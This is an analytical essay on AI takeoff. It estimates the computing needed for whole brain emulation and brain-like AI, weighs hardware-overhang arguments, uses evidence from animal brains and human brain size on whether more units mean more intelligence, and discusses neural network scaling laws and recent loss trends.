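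djbinder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, uses a model from Zanichelli and colleagues that lies between the first two. It divides each neuron into five electrical compartments and updates everything 10,000 times a second. Each synapse then needs 80,000 operations a second and each neuron 3.45 million:

(1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 8 × 10⁴) + (8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 3.45 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

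The synapses account for 98 per cent of the total. Bostrom reported a similar figure of 2 × 10¹⁹ in 2005, based on the Blue Brain project's plans for simulating a cortical column.

People usually measure AI hardware against the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can reach about 6.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s on the ordinary arithmetic that brain simulations use.

| What the computer has to do | FLOP/s | H100s needed for the arithmetic |
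|---|---|---|
| Run brain-like AI, at Byrnes's upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 1 or 2 |
| Match human abilities, at Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| Process every synaptic signal, as Bostrom counted them | 10¹⁷ | 1,500 |
| Simulate simple spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 |
| Simulate neurons with five compartments | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 209,000 |
| Simulate detailed electrical activity | 10²² | 150 million |
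| Add the chemistry inside cells | 10²⁵ | 150 billion |

Brain-like AI might need even fewer chips than the table suggests if it could use the H100's circuits for multiplying large blocks of numbers, which are about 15 times as fast as its general-purpose circuits. Today's AI models rely on these faster circuits, but the circuits are little use for simulating a brain because that work is scattered and irregular.

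### What supercomputers have run so far

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The Allen Institute reports that the simulation has nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (Dueweke, 2025). Each model neuron is a branching tree of compartments, and one second of brain activity took about 32 seconds to compute, according to *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025).

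The simulation was impressive, but it did not reproduce a mouse's whole brain. GeekWire (2025) reports that the team used general databases of cell types and connections instead of a scan of one animal's brain. The model therefore contains no particular mouse's memories. It also leaves out everything beyond the cortex, and the published animation shows the cortex at rest.

Fugaku can do about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the whole machine ran at full speed for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of mouse activity, it did 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A human brain has about 6,500 times as many synapses, so simulating it in real time at the same efficiency would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP/s. Simulations rarely use a computer's full speed, so modelling the neurons probably took much less arithmetic than these figures suggest. But an emulation would still need a computer large enough to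 allow for the idle time.

Researchers have run human-sized networks only with much simpler neurons. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion of them on 27 processors, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synapses' strengths, so the program had to regenerate the wiring at every step.

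In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, roughly 120 times slower than real time. Their network had 47.8 trillion synapses, less than a third of the brain's total. They based its wiring on MRI scans, which can't show individual connections. Simulations of this size show that computers can handle as many neurons as a human brain has, but they provide little evidence about how much detail a working mind needs.

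### Memory, and the price of an emulation

Izhikevich's problem remains. Zanichelli and colleagues say that memory and the links between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammal-sized brains.

djbinder shows how this affects a human emulation. Suppose the computer reads 16 bytes for every synapse at each of the 10,000 steps in a second:

1.7 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁴ × 16 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second

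An H100 can read about 3 × 10¹² bytes a second from its memory, so the job would take nine million of them, more than 40 times the number needed for the arithmetic.

Engineers can avoid most of this work. Neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second, so a given synapse receives no signal at more than 99.9 per cent of the steps. The program can ignore the synapse until a signal arrives, then work out in a single calculation how it has changed since the last one. At one signal a second, this cuts the arithmetic for synapses about 800-fold. The program must still update the neurons at every step, so the total falls only about 40-fold, and djbinder expects a 10- to 50-fold reduction in practice.

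An idle synapse still takes up memory, however. djbinder estimates that the emulation needs about 3.5 petabytes, including learning rules. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing it all takes about 44,000 chips. djbinder puts one emulation at 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or equivalent chips. At $2 an hour per H100, that costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

The lower end of that range depends on deleting the weakest synapses, perhaps as many as 90 per cent of them. Nobody has tested such deletion on a detailed brain simulation, and if it damages the mind, the high figure is the realistic one. The memo also includes a case where some of the learning data is stored more precisely, which would raise the memory to 4.5 petabytes and the number of chips to about 56,000.

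djbinder considers a cheaper option, which is to train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. This might work for a few seconds of behaviour. It is much less clear that the imitation would preserve how a person's beliefs and memories change over months or years, and producing the training data could mean running the full emulation for a long time first.

More chips wouldn't make the emulation much faster. Each step represents 0.1 milliseconds, so at normal speed the computer has 100 microseconds to finish it, and all the chips have to finish before the next step begins. With 20,000 chips, each handles 4.3 million neurons, which takes about 11 microseconds per step. At five times normal speed, the limit is 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times normal speed, the limit is 10 microseconds, too short even for the calculation.

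More chips would shorten the calculation, but not the time signals take to travel between them. At 100 times normal speed, each step would have to finish in one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to reach another chip and return. djbinder therefore puts the maximum at roughly five times human speed, far below the 1,000 times that Hanson expects to be typical. At five times normal speed and a middle price of $40,000 an hour, an hour of the copied person's thinking costs $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional.

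### Would machines think 10,000 times faster?

Supporters of a fast takeoff often promise far larger gains in speed. If Anyone Builds It's *How smart could a superintelligence get?* points out that transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one firing. The machine still comes out far ahead:

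10⁹ ÷ 10² ÷ 10³ = 10,000

A single transistor is faster than a single neuron, but a brain's 86 billion neurons all work at the same time, whereas each chip in djbinder's emulation has to share its circuits among millions of neurons. This sharing cancels nearly all of the transistor's speed advantage.

Physics doesn't rule out a 10,000-fold gain in speed. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. A signal in an optical cable travels at about 200 million metres a second and could cross a 15-metre computer in 75 nanoseconds, 20,000 times faster. To use that speed, engineers would have to build hardware with separate circuits for each neuron or small group of neurons.

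Brain-like AI could run faster than an emulation because it doesn't have to simulate brain activity in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. If thinking at human speed takes 100 sequential steps a second, then at 1,000 times that speed each step would have 10 microseconds, which is tight but possible for a machine spread over several chips. At 10,000 times, each step would have one microsecond, and a single message between chips would use all of it.

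Language models already write much faster than people talk. In 2024 the chip company Cerebras ran one with 70 billion adjustable numbers at about 2,100 tokens a second, roughly 600 times the speed of speech. This makes a gain of several hundred times look plausible for brain-like AI on special hardware, although producing text quickly is not the same as thinking quickly. Nobody has designed a machine that would achieve the 10,000-fold gain.

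### Why the last piece to arrive matters

The size of the hardware overhang depends on which part of the first human-level machine is developed last. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) considers forecasts that cheap hardware would lead to human-level software within about two decades. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a summary of their talk, explains why they doubted these forecasts. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable improvement in AI, which suggested that progress depended on rare insights.

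If hardware comes last, the first human-level AI will probably need about as much computing power as its builders can afford. They will have little left for extra copies, and further growth will have to wait for new chips. If software comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, so the builders can immediately run many copies, or use faster or larger versions, and the jump will be sharp. Salamon (2011) similarly argued that AI held back by software might run at far more than human speed from the start.

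Shulman and Sandberg concluded that someone who thinks human-level AI is far off because the software is hard should expect a more sudden change when it comes. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue consistently that the change would be both late and smooth.

Their argument works best if the first version is already efficient. Bostrom suggested that builders might first have to simulate every neuron, at 10¹⁷ operations a second, and only later learn to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with simpler code, cutting the total to 10¹⁴. The first version would then use up most of the spare hardware. Finding all the shortcuts would let the same computer run 1,000 minds instead of one, but this growth would take as long as finding the shortcuts.

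Training can create an overhang too. Training a large AI model takes far more computing than running it, and the same chips can run copies once training ends. Byrnes cites an estimate by the AI analyst Holden Karnofsky that training a human-level system might take several hundred million times as much computing as running one copy for a year. If so, chips that had trained the system for a year could then run several hundred million copies. Byrnes puts the ratio for brain-like AI at only about 20, since a person takes around 20 years to become a competent engineer. An emulation copied from a trained adult doesn't need this training, so it would not leave a large stock of training chips to run copies on.

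Emulation requires scanning, cell models and computers, and how suddenly it arrives may depend on which is ready last. Hanson expects the smoothest change if computers come last, because the first emulations would cost more than human workers and everyone could watch the price fall. If cell models come last, a laboratory could go from failed emulations to cheap, working ones with little warning.

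A delay in scanning would give people time to prepare, because progress in scanning is easy to follow and processing a human brain takes months. But a single good scan would be enough to fill every spare computer with copies, so growth would be gradual only if computers were also scarce.

Bostrom expected supercomputers to reach his upper estimate between 2015 and 2024, and neuroscientists to work out the brain's principles a few years before that. The supercomputer Fugaku had passed his estimate by 2020, but neuroscientists still haven't worked out those principles. If Bostrom's figures are right, brain-like AI now lacks only that understanding, and spare hardware has been building up for years.

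### How many minds could today's chips run?

djbinder uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026. The middle column below counts only the arithmetic, and the last one assumes one H100 for each mind.

| | Brain emulation (djbinder) | Carlsmith's central figure | Brain-like AI (Byrnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s for each mind | 10,000 to 40,000 | 15 | 1 |
| Minds on all the chips | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2.7 million | 40 million |
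| Minds on 1 per cent of the chips | 10 to 40 | 27,000 | 400,000 |
| Cost per hour | $20,000 to $80,000 | $30 | $2 |

Even if emulations ran on every AI chip in the world at five times normal speed, they would do no more thinking than 20,000 people. They would be a valuable research staff, but an extremely expensive one. On Byrnes's estimate, the same chips could run about 40 million of his machines, more than four times the world's roughly nine million researchers. In Shulman's growth model, a difference this large in the starting workforce can shorten the timescale from years to days. Nobody could take over all the chips at once, because their owners already use them for other AI, but 1 per cent of them could still run 400,000 of Byrnes's machines.

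If an emulation were finished today, hardware would therefore clearly have come last. Its thinking would cost at least 40 times as much as a professional's, and even if computing prices halved every two years, as Hanson assumed, closing that gap would take more than ten years. But by the late 2040s, Schons's date for the first human emulation, twenty years of halving would have cut the middle price from $40,000 an hour to about $40. If prices fall that far, the first emulation could have a large hardware overhang.

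## Would more units mean more intelligence?

Spare computing power could run extra copies of a human-level mind or one mind with more units than a human brain. On the bolder reading of premise 5, the larger mind would think better as well as do more work. Nobody has built such a mind from the brain's units, so the best evidence comes from animals with brains of different sizes and from artificial neural networks, which engineers have been enlarging for decades.

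### From chimpanzees to people

The blogger Scott Alexander made the evolutionary argument in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016). Evolution needed about fifty million years and major redesigns of several brain structures to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees. It then needed only about five million years and very minor structural changes to get from chimpanzees to people. Alexander concluded that once evolution had found the right design, greater intelligence came mostly from more computing power.

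Alexander used an imaginary scale to show what this might mean for AI. Chimpanzees score 60, the least intelligent people 90, average people 98 and Einstein 100. If machines gain two points a year, they need 15 years to get from chimpanzee level to the bottom of the human range, but only five more to reach Einstein. This conclusion depends entirely on the gaps between the scores, which he based on evolution. The time evolution took to make a change is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it.

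Alexander also underestimated how long evolution had to develop complicated new algorithms after the australopithecines, small-brained relatives of ours that walked upright. He wrote that it had only a few hundred thousand years, which he considered too short, but the australopithecines died out about two million years ago.

The anatomical evidence supports his view, though. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, from her group, reports that the human brain follows the same rules of proportion as other primate brains and stands out only in its number of neurons. People have about three times as many as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

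Not everyone accepts that the proportions are the same. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* repeats an old finding that the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. But Katerina Semendeferi, whose work features in Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*, found that the frontal lobe as a whole takes up about the same share in people as in great apes. If the older finding is right, evolution also changed how much of the cortex does each job, and a builder who only added units would miss that change.

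### Elephants, whales and ravens

Brain size alone is a bad measure of intelligence. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* notes that a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet the cow is no smarter. Biologists often explain this by saying that big bodies need big brains to run them. Alexander's essay *Neurons And Intelligence* objects that an elephant has the same number of limbs as a mouse, and that the shrew has the largest brain relative to its body.

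The number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than the number in the whole brain. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but that 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum. Its cortex weighed twice as much as a human one but held a third as many neurons. This is consistent with *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Cortical Evolution in Mammals*, which rates elephants below chimpanzees at using tools and recognising themselves in mirrors.

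| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex, or a bird's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | About 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus monkey | 90 g | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Long-finned pilot whale | About 3 kg | 37 billion (disputed) |

The figures for birds come from Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues, who showed in 2016 that parrots and crows pack their neurons very tightly. This partly explains how such small brains can be so capable. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens could choose a tool and save it for later about as well as great apes do in similar tests. If ravens can match apes with about a fifth of the neurons, even on a few tasks, the way a brain uses its neurons must matter a lot.

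Pilot whales are a bigger problem for premise 5. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that their neocortex has more than twice as many neurons as ours. Herculano-Houzel doubts the estimate because it relies on small samples of a very large brain. If the estimate is right, having many cortical neurons isn't enough for human-like intelligence, and supporters of the premise need an explanation such as Bostrom's suggestion that dolphins lack an interest in abstract ideas.

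The elephant is also a problem for the idea that the repeated unit is a column. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 10,800 neurons under each square millimetre of its cortex, compared with 80,000 in people and 123,000 in squirrel monkeys. They concluded that the cortex can't have grown simply by adding identical columns side by side. We can therefore learn much less from evolution about the effects of adding columns than about the effects of adding neurons.

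Machines might be able to keep adding units beyond the point where brains stopped growing. *Why don't apes have bigger brains?* (Yong, 2012) describes research suggesting that apes couldn't eat enough to support more neurons. Alexander suggested that human heads had become too big for the birth canal. Neither limit applies to a computer. But if these limits stopped brains from growing, nobody has seen how much a primate would have gained from a brain larger than ours.

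### Bigger brains among people

People with bigger brains score slightly better on intelligence tests. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (2022), Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues combined studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24, so brain volume accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. The correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 depending on how they analysed the data. Family background doesn't seem to explain the link, because James Lee and colleagues (2019) compared siblings and still found a correlation of 0.18.

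Brain volume has a standard deviation of roughly 10 per cent, and IQ has one of 15 points. Given a correlation of 0.24 between them, a person whose brain is 10 per cent larger than average should score about 3.6 points above average (0.24 × 15). If each further 10 per cent increase in volume added another 3.6 points, tripling the brain's volume would add about 40. That would put an average person in the top 0.5 per cent, a big improvement but well short of what Kurzweil expects from extra neocortex.

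A human brain is also about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and the gap in ability looks much bigger than 40 IQ points. Either differences within one species are a poor guide to how much a larger brain helps, or something besides size separates people from chimpanzees.

Comparing the sexes suggests that brain size alone has little effect on intelligence. Men's brains are about 11 per cent larger on average, so the same calculation predicts a gap of about four points. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that average intelligence differs very little or not at all between the sexes, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

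### Was it culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich offers a different explanation of the human leap. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people owe most of their power to what they learn from one another. Once our ancestors had useful skills to pass on, such as cooking and toolmaking, the best learners were more likely to survive. This favoured bigger brains and better social learning, so each generation could pass on more. Such a feedback loop could change one species suddenly and leave the others far behind.

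Henrich's examples include the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who starved in the Australian interior in 1861, in a place where Aboriginal people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a local fern, but didn't know all the steps needed to make it safe to eat. Their large brains couldn't replace knowledge that Aboriginal people had built up over many generations.

A 2007 experiment also suggests that social learning sets people apart. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about 36 per cent. At that age, however, most of the growth in children's reasoning is still to come.

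Culture can't be the whole explanation, because it only helps a brain that can absorb it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees at home almost like children. The chimpanzees learned to follow instructions, and some learned many signs, but none learned to converse as a child does. Some difference in the brain had to come first, and extra neurons may have been part of it.

The extra neurons may have had such a large effect because they took our ancestors across a threshold, after which they could pass on and improve ideas. A machine larger than a human brain would already be past that threshold, and nobody knows whether there is a higher one that would let extra units have such a large effect again.

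In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), Magnus Vinding calls it deceptive to compare the gap between chimpanzees and humans with the gap between humans and AI. He argues that people can already use physics to work out the limits of a computer built around a star, whereas chimpanzees can hardly understand human politics or science. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI would baffle people as much as we baffle chimpanzees. But it doesn't mean people could keep up, since a chess player can know all the rules and still lose to a computer every time.

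Paul Christiano made a different objection in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so their ancestors could have been one small change away from those abilities without that change ever occurring. AI companies look for useful abilities all the time, so they should find many intermediate steps. Byrnes would reply that they can't find those steps if they are working on the wrong algorithm.

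Within weeks, a new AI can read most of what people have written, so it doesn't have to repeat thousands of years of cultural progress to reach human level. Beyond that level, it would have to make new discoveries itself. If Henrich is right, many AIs that share what they learn might achieve more than a single very large one.

### Seventy years with a known unit

Artificial neural networks offer a more direct test, because people have known their basic unit since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified neuron that fires if the sum of its inputs passes a threshold. They proved that networks of these units could carry out any operation in basic logic, but somebody had to set every connection by hand. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers. By then researchers had a unit and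 a learning rule, which is roughly what Bostrom hoped neuroscience would provide.

The large gains came much later. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with 60 million adjustable connections, in an image-recognition contest. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled photographs using two gaming graphics cards. Its error rate was 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2020 OpenAI used it to build GPT-3, which has 175 billion connections. The units in all these networks still work much as McCulloch and Pitts proposed.

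Hardware explains a lot of the delay. Training AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1986, could do about 1.9 × 10⁹ a second, so it would have needed more than eight years at full speed. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, which would have taken the same machine five million years.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using each year's best published methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of 12, while better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. They used far less computing than AI companies do, so the balance could be different in large models. Still, most of the improvement they measured came from better training data, with the basic unit unchanged.

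### What a scaling law predicts

To measure what they gain from making a network larger, engineers usually track its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and gives a probability for "chocolate" as the next one. Engineers take the negative natural logarithm of that probability, do the same for every other word in a long text, and average the results. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect one would have a loss of zero.

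*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that loss falls very predictably as models get more computing, more data and more connections. A common form of the law, given in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is:

L = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here *C* is the amount of computing, *L∞* is a floor that no amount of computing can get below, and *A* sets how far above the floor the curve starts. The exponent *α* determines how quickly the curve falls toward the floor as computing increases. In the 2020 study, *α* was about 0.05 when computing was used efficiently.

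Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 0.5 and a first model has a loss of 1.0. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 11 per cent of the remaining gap between a model's loss and that minimum.

| Computing, compared with the first model | Loss | Improvement from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 0.897 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.854 | 0.043 |
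| 1,000,000 | 0.751 | 0.031 |

Halving the gap takes a million times as much computing. If the original model cost $1 million to train, one with half the gap would cost $1 trillion at the same prices. Under the same law, a 10 per cent increase in computing closes only 0.5 per cent of the gap. If brains follow a similar curve, that would help explain why brain size makes so little difference to intelligence among people.

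But small falls in loss can bring large gains in ability. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's private computer code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These small differences add up over a long text. On a passage of 100 words or word-pieces, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the correct passage about three million (e¹⁵) times more probable.

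Nobody had worked out beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. An engineer can therefore use a scaling law to forecast how well a larger network will predict text, but not whether it will do original research.

Adding units also helps only if the network has enough data to learn from. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that a network too big for its data leaves many of its connections poorly trained. A brain-like machine with ten times as many units as a person might gain little from one human childhood's worth of experience, so its builders would probably have to give it more.

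### The faster fall of 2026

On a curve like this one, steady growth in computing should bring smaller and smaller gains, but OpenAI's recent gains appear to have grown. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that tests AI models. They found the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

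With unchanged methods and the exponent of 0.05 from the example above, a fall from 0.90 to 0.74, about a year's progress at the new pace, would need roughly 27,000 times as much computing if the floor is 0.5, or 50 times as much if the floor is zero. The floor for OpenAI's code is unknown, and its exponent may be different, but even a 50-fold increase is a lot for one year. Better data and training methods probably account for much of the progress.

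The LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and that its president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. gw thinks the company fixed its problems, applied its saved-up improvements all at once and used computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which fits this account. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

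If gw is right, the fast fall should slow down once OpenAI has caught up. The fall would still be a useful example for the repeated-unit argument, because it shows how quickly a network can improve when ideas and hardware have accumulated and someone removes the obstacle. A discovery about the brain might have the same effect on a larger scale.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes current AI capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trying tasks and getting rewards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among reasoning models that anyone can download,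 ability at equal loss still rose about half as fast as it did for the best open models overall. Adding units and improving their predictions is therefore only part of how machines have become more capable.

### If someone found the brain's unit tomorrow

Neural networks are strong evidence that a very simple unit can support high ability if there are enough copies of it. But that ability may come long after someone discovers the unit. McCulloch and Pitts's paper came 69 years before AlexNet, and even backpropagation, a working learning rule, came 26 years before it.

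The delay might be much shorter for the brain's basic processing unit. McCulloch and Pitts had no electronic computers to run their neurons on. If Byrnes or Carlsmith is right about the computing power required, today's chips could run a brain-like AI as soon as someone works out how to build it. Thousands of engineers also already know how to train large networks.

The search for a good design could still take years. Google's researchers trained the smaller of their first two main transformers with about 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, only seven times as many as AlexNet. Working at the same speed as they did on AlexNet in 2012, that model's two gaming cards could have trained the transformer in about six weeks, so the necessary hardware existed at least five years before anyone published the design.

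Researchers might also underestimate a new design. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many improvements do little in small models and much more in large ones. In his made-up example, one design saves about a tenth of the computing in a small training run but three-quarters in a run 100,000 times larger. Bostrom's early doubts about backpropagation were a mistake of this kind. A correct model of the brain's unit could look just as unpromising until somebody paid for a large test, and could then improve very quickly.
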